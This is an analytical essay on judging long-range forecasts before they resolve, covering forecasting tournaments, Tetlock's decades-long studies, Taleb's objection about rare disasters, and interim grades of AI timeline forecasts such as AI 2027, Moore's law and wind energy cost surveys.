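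Suppose a forecaster alternates between 20% and 60% for five revisions, starting at 20% and ending at 60%. The movement is 5 × 0.16, or 0.80, yet the forecaster is less certain than at the start. A forecaster who starts at 20% and responds correctly to evidence has an average movement of at most 0.16, so the chance of reaching 0.80 is at most one in five. A single record like this is only suggestive, but several on unrelated questions would be strong evidence of overreaction.

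On date questions, a forecaster's probability can fall steadily without any error. If the device hasn't arrived after six years, Ana's probability that it will arrive within the original ten years has fallen gradually from 63% to 33%. She has made no mistake, because each year also carried a chance that the device would arrive and her probability would jump to 100%, which balanced the expected decline. A scorer who examines only open questions will therefore see honest forecasts drift downward. This is another form of the early-yes bias, and including resolved questions corrects it.

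The test is better at identifying bad forecasters than good ones. At least until questions start to resolve, it can't distinguish a good forecaster from one who says 50% to everything and never updates. Someone who copies an efficient market will also pass, as will someone with a mistaken view that no news has yet contradicted. And, as with conditional forecasts, when many forecasters revise together after one surprise, their revisions are weak evidence.

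### Errors that everybody shares

The main objection to scoring without outcomes is that it rewards forecasters who make the same mistake as everyone else and penalizes those who avoid it. In the COVID-19 study, the median forecast in August 2020 of US deaths for 2021 was 110,212, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by late September 2021. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who had said 317,000 would have scored worse than someone who said 110,000. The teams hadn't communicated, but they had probably read much the same epidemiological models and news. Forecasters have also collectively underestimated AI progress. If the biosecurity experts had been scored against one another on when AI would match top virologists, anyone who gave the right date would have been far from the median. Adding more forecasters doesn't help, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ between them.

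Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that superforecasters have been well calibrated on many kinds of question, so nobody has reason to expect a particular bias in them. This explains why a forecaster shouldn't adjust for a suspected bias in the panel, but it doesn't show that the panel is unbiased. The evidence for their calibration also comes mostly from questions that resolve within about a year.

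Choosing references that are likely to make different mistakes seems more promising. Karger, Monrad and colleagues describe work by Scoblic and others, who identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school's members would say. Zhang and colleagues suggest paying extra to forecasters whose answers correlate little with everyone else's, since many forecasters may soon rely on similar AI models. Random answers would also qualify, so the bonus would need a separate check on quality.

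Other replies are partial. The truth serum can bring out what a knowledgeable minority knows, but not what nobody knows. A later crowd may have seen evidence that exposes the earlier error, but that means waiting for the evidence. Still, most long-range forecasts currently earn no score, and in the 2021 experiment, people whose answers earned no score did worse than people scored against the panel.

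People who predict their peers well may not predict the world well. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and experts gave probabilities of disasters up to 2100 and predicted one another's answers, with bonuses that depended partly on those predictions. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

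This may not be evidence for the lower figures, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone with typical views may predict their peers well without knowing more about the world. The institute called skill at predicting peers an early indicator that it was still testing. The tournament included questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050, so researchers can compare each participant's skill at predicting peers with their accuracy as the answers come in.

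## Does accuracy on near questions carry over to distant ones?

The organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament wanted to know, among other things, whether people who forecast well over a few years hold any particular view of the risks up to 2100. From June to October 2022, 169 people worked on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. Williams, in a post written with the organizers, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group moved the other much, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how participants did on them.

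### The first 38 answers

Superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations above the least accurate, and the differences were not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

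Individual participants did not beat forecasts of either "no change" or a continuation of the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat "no change", but it didn't beat the trend. On these questions, combining forecasts would have helped a reader much more than picking the right group.

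Both groups also made some large errors, in opposite directions on AI and climate technology.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | AI reached it |
| The same for MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | AI reached it |
| The same for QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | AI reached it |
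| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Gold in July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

In every row the experts expected more change than the superforecasters. That helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology, so the overall tie may partly reflect the mix of questions. If we treat each group as a single forecaster, the four AI rows favor the experts by 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 to 1, which multiply to about 65 to 1. But all four results share a cause, rapid progress in language models, so the fair combined figure could be as low as 3 or 4 to 1. These results are also evidence only about the speed of AI progress, not its dangers.

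### Accuracy since 2022 and estimates for 2100

The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with the risks they had estimated for 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), written before these questions resolved, had to choose between the two groups' estimates of biological catastrophe and used the superforecasters'. It gave three reasons: people who predicted their peers well had given lower risk estimates, people with high estimates showed signs of a pessimistic bias, and "some scant evidence" on track records favored superforecasters. The tie in the tournament does not strengthen the third reason.

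The 38 questions could have revealed only a fairly strong link between skill and risk estimates. A study of 169 people has about a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21 if it measures both things perfectly, but a score on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. If, for illustration, skill accounted for 3% of the variation in people's scores on a single question and luck for the rest, it would account for 54% of the variation in average scores over 38 independent questions, or 24% if shared causes made the 38 equivalent to only ten. For the same chance of detection, the true correlation would then have to be about 0.29 with 38 independent questions and 0.44 with the equivalent of ten. A true correlation of 0.3 would put the most skilled quarter about 0.4 standard deviations from the average view. That difference would be worth knowing about, and the tournament could easily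 have missed it.

A precise zero would mean that accurate and inaccurate participants hold much the same range of views about 2100, so knowing who is accurate doesn't favor any estimate. It would leave open whether the accurate ones are better at distant forecasts, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. A zero could also come from two real links that cancel out. People who expect technology to advance quickly gained on the AI questions and lost on the hydrogen one, and they may also see AI as more dangerous.

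The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%, so a "yes" would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favor the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Other questions cover hydrogen costs and carbon capture again, along with global temperature, the share of electricity from solar and wind, and the share of US output from software. Most forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 were so low that forecasters' scores will barely differ if none occurs.

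The main gain will be a direct test of carry-over, comparing the same people's accuracy after three years and after eight. The test has one weakness, which is that all the forecasts date from the same few months of 2022. A person who underrated AI then will probably lose points in both batches for the same mistake, so some of what looks like lasting skill, or a lasting lack of it, will come from a single opinion that affected both scores.

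### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

There is one small study of longer gaps. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts after the last ones resolved in 2022.

In both years, the forecasters judged how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. People counted as experts if they had worked on the topic professionally, which made 15 nuclear experts across the two years and nine border experts. Everybody spent roughly a minute per country.

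The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. "Base rate" always predicts the share of cases in which change occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and horizon | "No change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
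| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On borders, experts and non-experts beat both simple rules by the same margin at every horizon. Expertise improved accuracy only on nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to countries that declared nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions may explain most of the experts' forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons program, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions deter it. Building a bomb also depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political science has no comparable account of when borders move.

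After five years, when very little had happened, the nuclear experts had only tied with a forecast of "no change", but after ten they were far ahead of it. That forecast is hardest to beat early on, so tournament participants who lost to it after three years may still beat it by 2050.

The evidence is still thin. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance, and they admit that a skeptic could call the questions easy and the period placid. Only three countries became nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate cases, though the same three events recur throughout. The horizons also overlap. Pakistan tested a nuclear weapon in 1998, so a forecaster who in 1997 had thought this likely scored well at 5, 10 and 25 years. Some of the apparent carry-over from near to distant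 accuracy is therefore built into the questions.

The experts kept their lead in some reasonable checks: when Tetlock and colleagues scored only the three countries that declared, when they added the most likely suspects, such as Iran, and when they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb. Averaging forecasts helped most at 25 years, which fits the large gain from using the median in the 2022 tournament.

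The 1997 group also gave the probability that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the first 25 years, the nuclear experts' average was 11% and the others' was 18%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. But the two groups' averages were nearly the same for 50 years (29% and 30%) and for 100 years (40% and 42%), so, as in the later tournament, knowing who had been more accurate gave no reason to raise or lower the distant estimate.

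### Accuracy by horizon on forecasting sites

Public forecasting sites have many forecasts but few long-range ones. In 2021 Charles Dillon, writing for the research organization Rethink Priorities, collected 47,548 resolved forecasts from PredictionBook, a site for hobbyists. Only 1,369, about 3%, were made more than five years ahead.

| Time from forecast to answer | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
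|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

The better scores on long questions are more likely to come from easier questions than from people predicting the distant future better than the near one. Suppose half of the events in short questions happen but only a tenth of those in long questions do. Someone who knows only these two frequencies, and uses them as forecasts, gets a Brier score of 0.25 on the short questions and 0.09 on the long ones, where lower is better.

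The fair comparison is between forecasts made at different times on the same question. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the blogger niplav, makes this comparison with data from PredictionBook and Metaculus, and finds that forecasts made closer to resolution were generally more accurate on both sites. Across questions, the pattern disappeared or reversed. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled.

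Dillon's data do show one error that grows on longer questions, which is that predicted events happened less often than forecasters expected. A correction that Dillon fitted to the longest forecasts would lower an 80% forecast to about 58%, although Dillon advises treating the exact figures with caution. Because of the early-yes bias, the true shortfall may be larger.

Neither site can show how far ahead people can usefully forecast. niplav's estimates of the horizon at which forecasts become no better than chance range from under a day to more than 10²⁰ years, depending on the curve and how the forecasts are grouped. Curves fitted by Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear experts would still beat a 50–50 guess after 100 years, while forecasts about borders would fall to that level just after 50. These projections deserve little weight, because the curves were fitted to only three horizons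 and predicting "no change" easily beats a 50–50 guess.

Older forecasts don't supply the missing evidence. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. That was close to the actual figure of about 6.1 billion, but the forecast came with no probability and no competing forecast to compare it with.

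### Taleb, Tetlock and rare disasters

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with middling probabilities. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that question writers for the US intelligence community's tournament aimed for events they thought 10% to 90% likely. Long-range forecasters put many risks at 1% or less. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme events, thinks skill on questions with middling probabilities is no guide to skill on questions about such unlikely events. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) set off an exchange that ran until 2023.

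The core of the argument is a distinction between the chance that a loss *X* exceeds some threshold *K* and the expected loss from such events. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected loss as

*K* × P(*X* > *K*) + ∫_K^∞ P(*X* > *x*) d*x*.

A yes-or-no question tests only P(*X* > *K*), but the integral depends on how quickly the probability falls as losses grow. Suppose two people both give a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills more than a million. One thinks the probability of larger tolls falls with the cube of the death toll, and the other with its 1.2 power. Their forecasts would always get the same score on that question, yet they imply 30,000 and 120,000 expected deaths a year. If the power is 1 or less, the integral is infinite, and Taleb and colleagues put the power for both pandemics and wars below 1. The world's population caps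 the real figure, but the estimate then depends almost entirely on the worst cases.

Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) argues that a good yes-or-no record can be a bad sign under some distributions. If disasters become rarer but larger, a person who keeps predicting "no" builds a better record while the expected loss rises.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that the tournaments were not designed to estimate the size of disasters. They concede that the benefit of their methods probably falls toward zero as events get rarer. But they argue that precaution also relies on probabilities, because unless people can tell which disasters are more plausible, anyone with a frightening story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. They also ask what a prudent US president would have done in the fall of 2019 if early warnings had raised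 the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues ask in return what decision would change if a forecast of conflict in the South China Sea went from 15% to 17%.

Taleb's mathematics is right, and it matters for any question of the form "will more than a million people die?" It is a much weaker objection to forecasts of human extinction, because no larger loss is possible. For other disasters, a scorer can ask for probabilities at several thresholds, such as one, ten and a hundred million deaths, and score each of them. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers accept that disasters on this scale require forecasts of whole distributions and a log score.

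It remains an empirical question whether people who are good at telling 30% from 60% are also good at telling 0.1% from 1%. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers say that nobody has tested superforecasting on risks this unlikely.

Testing forecasters on rare events would take many questions. If one forecaster says 1%, another says 0.1%, and the first is right, it takes about 164 independent questions on average before the results favor the first by 10 to 1. If 0.1% is right, it takes about 342 to favor the second by that much. The 25 years without a nuclear attack favored the 1997 experts' average forecast over the non-experts' by only 1.09 to 1, and a single attack would have favored the non-experts by 1.6 to 1. An organizer could collect several hundred rare-event questions in a year by asking about individual banks, dams or small wars. It would still be uncertain whether skill at those questions carries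 over to forecasting a world war, though that is a smaller leap than from ordinary near-term questions.

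## How have long-range forecasts of computing and AI held up part-way?

Computing is a good field for interim scoring because companies and testers publish new figures every few months. The most detailed check so far is of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, a fictional company builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. The scenario includes many numbers for 2025 and 2026, such as revenues and test scores, so that readers can check it along the way. It covers only a few years, but Kokotajlo and colleagues also publish probability distributions over dates that extend for decades.

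### The pace-of-progress multiplier

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion in June, about two months later, but OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months. One natural way to calculate the multiplier is to divide the predicted time by the actual time, which gives 2/6, or 0.33. If "June" is read as the end of June, the multiplier is 3/6, or 0.5. Over such short periods, a few weeks' ambiguity can change the multiplier by half.

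If a predicted target wasn't reached in time, a grader can use the share of the predicted change that took place. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 of the 13 predicted points, which gives a multiplier of 0.19.

Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%, but the figure depends on the weighting. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. They prefer the lower figures because they think the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. That argument is reasonable, and it lowered their own grade. But the choice of weights moved the result by as much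 as 26 points, so scorers should fix the weights before the data arrive.

The forecasters turned the grade into a date by stretching the rest of the scenario. The scenario's rapid takeoff spans 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

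The scenario was faster than most of its forecasters expected, so a pace below 100% doesn't show that they expected AI to advance too quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's co-authors, suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. If we take the middle of each year, those dates were 39 and 63 months away, compared with 23 in the scenario. AI progress would therefore have matched Kokotajlo's median at about 59% of the scenario's pace and Lifland's at about 37%. By this simple calculation, a grade of 65% meant that AI was moving slightly faster than Kokotajlo's median forecast and much faster than Lifland's.

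### One measurement, two grades

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks they can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a skilled person would take. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the horizon at 80% success was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the scenario's website, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind it.

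The website's curve contained a programming error, which the forecasters explain in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a reply to a pseudonymous critic. They had meant each doubling of the horizon to take 15% less time than the one before, but the code applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's *logarithm*. For example, growth from 8 minutes to 64 is three doublings of the horizon but only one doubling of its base-2 logarithm, from 3 to 6. The faulty curve rose too high in 2025, so a system that was on the model's intended schedule looked a third too slow. By early 2027, the faulty curve was close to the intended one.

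The 0.66 grade is for the forecast that the public saw, and the 1.04 grade is for the model. The public curve seems fairer for judging the forecasters' record, since it was the one that readers could act on. The forecasters also chose the "typical run" later, from among those that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The model's grade is more useful for predicting what AI will do next, because the public curve reflected a programming error.

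The error also made new METR results look like weaker support for the forecast than they would have against the model's own, lower curve. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, another of the authors, had cited those results in favor of their curve, although Kokotajlo said at the time that it was "way too early to call".

### The August regrade

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the grade to about 75% of the scenario's pace, with a range of 70% to 90% depending on the measures and how they were averaged. If this grade is comparable to the earlier 65%, progress must have sped up in 2026. At 65%, the first nine months covered 5.9 months of the scenario. At 75%, the first sixteen and a half months covered 12.4. The difference is 6.5 scenario months in seven and a half months of 2026, a pace of about 87%.

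But the grades aren't fully comparable, because the list of predictions had changed. The forecasters dropped the mid-2025 test scores, including the very poor SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly done well. They also left out a prediction about a Chinese company's computing power because they lacked data. These changes push the grade in both directions, so the two totals don't show how much of the ten-point rise came from AI itself.

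Two other measures complicated the grade. The forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up software research in early 2025, after a METR trial found that developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. That lowered the grade even though the speed-up had been growing since. Their largest error was on public concern about AI, because a survey showed no growth in the share of people naming AI as a concern. When a reader objected that public attention has no bearing on how fast AI improves, the forecasters agreed that they perhaps should have excluded this measure, which would have made the pace look faster.

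### Did the grades move the forecasters' dates?

The table shows the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave at different times. AGI here means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is the equivalent for a company's whole research staff.

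| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

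The 2025 move to later dates came before anyone had graded the scenario. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* (2026), Lifland moved to later dates in July because of the METR trial and corrections to the model, and again in November because of early results from a new model. Correcting the problems critics had found moved one version's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029.

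In April 2026 both men moved their dates earlier by more than a year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. The update cites the 65% grade only as additional support. In August, Kokotajlo said the new grade had moved his date one month earlier.

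The November revision was the most dramatic, and it had little to do with the grades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, were responding mainly to a METR report estimating that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They inferred that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 to the power 0.8), which put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. On this measure alone, 19 months of real time had covered 24 months of the scenario, a multiplier of about 1.26.

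Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' fastest model-based distribution had given an acceleration that large by November less than a 4% chance. A rival who had given it 20% would now lead them by more than 5 to 1. However, the outcome is an estimate, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the true speed-up were near the bottom of that range, the model's forecast would look much better.

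The overall grades had almost no effect on the dates, but some of the evidence behind those grades had a large effect. That seems right, because the model already used the time horizons as an input, and also giving the grades a lot of weight would have counted the time horizons twice.

Since August 2026, the forecasters have also assumed in their dates that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, it was unclear whether they were allowing for government action. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI down, a scorer would have to void the forecasts for 2027. The forecasters haven't set a rule for how much of a slowdown counts, so someone would have to decide.

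### The 2025 forecasting survey

In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people forecast AI's progress over 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most found the survey through the site's newsletter and social media posts. Half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group expected unusually fast progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
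|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
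| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters overestimated only one of the five test scores, SWE-bench Verified, which AI 2027 had also overestimated. They were almost exactly right on two and too low on the other two. The second starting figures for SWE-bench and FrontierMath come from OpenAI's o3 model, whose results arrived while the survey was open, so some people were forecasting from an outdated score.

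Revenue was their largest underestimate, partly because the survey used an outdated starting point. It gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. The optimists underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, but AI 2027 came close for OpenAI alone, predicting $18 billion against an actual figure of about $20 billion.

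Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Three questions are too few to judge any forecaster, and a company's rating of its own products is an unreliable way to resolve a question about danger.

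People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher test scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, researchers could not tell from forecasters' accuracy over three years who was right about 2100. The dispute may be about how much high test scores mean for real work, rather than about the scores themselves. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects human-level AI to take decades, differs from Lifland largely on this point.

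### Surveys of AI researchers

The oldest forecasts of this kind from a large group are only now about ten years old. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach various milestones. They repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

The table shows some milestones that have since been tested. The last column assumes a constant yearly chance, chosen to match the 50% date, as in the Ana and Ben example.

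| Milestone and survey year | 50% date | What happened | Chance of arriving that early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at top-level poker (2016) | About 2020 | Achieved in 2019 | 44% |
| Write simple programs from a description (2016) | About 2024 | Achieved in 2021 | 34% |
| Write a good high-school essay (2016) | 2026 | Achieved in late 2022 | 34% |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker (2016) | About 2022 | Not achieved by then | – |
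| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem (2023) | About 2050 | Achieved in 2026 | 7% |

The essay and programming forecasts were off by years, but an outcome with a 34% chance does little to refute them. Both misses came from the same advance in language models, so they count as little more than one. The researchers were too optimistic about laundry and too pessimistic about writing, which suggests they misjudged which abilities would come first.

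The mathematics forecast did much worse. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a problem of that kind, but it took three. A forecaster who had given AI an even chance of doing so by the end of 2026 would now lead the survey by about 7 to 1.

The researchers' forecasts of when AI will outperform people at every task also moved. The year by which they gave this a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Their answers also depended heavily on wording. In 2016 they gave about 45 years for AI to beat humans at all tasks but about 120 years for it to be able to do all human jobs, even though jobs are made up of tasks. Anyone scoring the 2016 forecasts will need to know which of these two answers to use.

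### Two graders, one essay

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which he argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Jamie Harris graded its claims in March 2026. Another scorecard, in mid-2026, listed three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

Both graders thought AI revenue was behind the roughly $100 billion a year sketched in the essay. Harris's most generous figure was about $60 billion, or 60% of the sketch. The later scorecard's figures, about $25 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic, total about 45%. Much of the difference between the two estimates could come from counting two companies rather than the whole industry.

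The graders' agreement on other claims is weaker evidence than it looks, because graders rely on one another's work. For example, the essay expected computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each to grow about threefold a year. The later scorecard marked this as on track, but it relied on an audit that Nathan Delisle had published in June 2025, so the two are not independent confirmations.

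The sharpest dispute was over the essay's claim that open-source AI, which anyone can download, would fade as companies guarded their secrets. The later grader marked this wrong because the best open models were only three to six months behind, but admitted that the claim still held on a narrower reading, in which only the very best models stay private. A reader called it a miss but not a clear one, since private models were still attracting heavy investment. They largely agreed about the facts but disagreed about what Aschenbrenner had predicted. The grader said the verdict would change if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two successive generations of models. This condition makes future grades easier to check, but the grader set it two years after the essay.

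### Moore's law and the chip roadmaps

Chips have a much longer record. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, from about 64 to about 65,000. In 1975 he found that the industry had kept close to that rate, and he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. The table applies the two-year rate to Intel's first microprocessor, which had 2,300 transistors in 1971.

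| Year | Chip | Actual transistors | Two-year doubling since 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Intel 486 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium 4 | 42 million | 53 million |
| 2020 | Apple M1 | 16 billion | 55 billion |
| 2020 | Nvidia A100 | 54 billion | 55 billion |

The forecast for 2020 is almost exactly right if the grader uses Nvidia's very large data-center chip, but more than three times too high if the grader uses Apple's laptop chip. Even for Apple's chip, the average doubling time since 1971 was about 2.2 years. Small errors in a growth rate become large errors in the level after fifty years, so a grader should say beforehand whether the growth rate or the level will count.

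Chipmakers later turned the trend into a shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, which set targets up to 15 years ahead. The companies that wrote it also built the chips and bought the machines to make them, so its accuracy partly reflected their ability to coordinate.

The 2001 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors expected the fastest processors to run at about 4 gigahertz in 2004, 11.5 in 2010 and 29 in 2016. By late 2004 Intel was selling a 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4, so after three years the forecast would have looked almost exactly right. But faster chips were producing too much heat, and manufacturers began putting several processors on each chip instead. Typical desktop processors still ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz in 2010 and 2016, so the forecasts were about three times too high for 2010 and seven times too high for 2016.

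## How have long-range forecasts of energy technology held up part-way?

The forecast of processor speeds looked right after three years but later failed. A well-known forecast of wind power costs looked badly wrong after five years but may still prove close in the United States.

### Two surveys of wind experts

In late 2015, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues asked 163 specialists to forecast the levelized cost of wind power, the price per megawatt-hour that would just cover building, running and financing a wind farm over its life (*Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, 2016). For 2020, 2030 and 2050, each expert gave a median, a low figure with a 10% chance that costs would be lower, and a high figure with a 10% chance that they would be higher.

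Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, checked earlier expert forecasts of wind energy costs. Between 2014 and 2019, the cost of onshore wind fell by 28% to 36%, depending on the data used, and that of offshore wind by 28% to 49%. Costs fell about as much in those five years as the experts had expected in sixteen. On the higher estimates, they had already fallen as far as the experts expected by 2050.

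Costs had also dropped below the experts' low case. A rival forecaster who had given a fall that large a 50% chance would lead them by 5 to 1. The onshore and offshore misses share causes, so together they are only slightly more evidence than a single miss.

Wiser and colleagues suggest that auctions for wind contracts pushed developers to cut costs, and that turbines grew faster than expected. Interest rates and steel prices also fell. The survey had told experts to assume that such conditions would stay the same, so a fair grader would not count these changes against them. But the changes explain a gap of only about 5% of the onshore cost.

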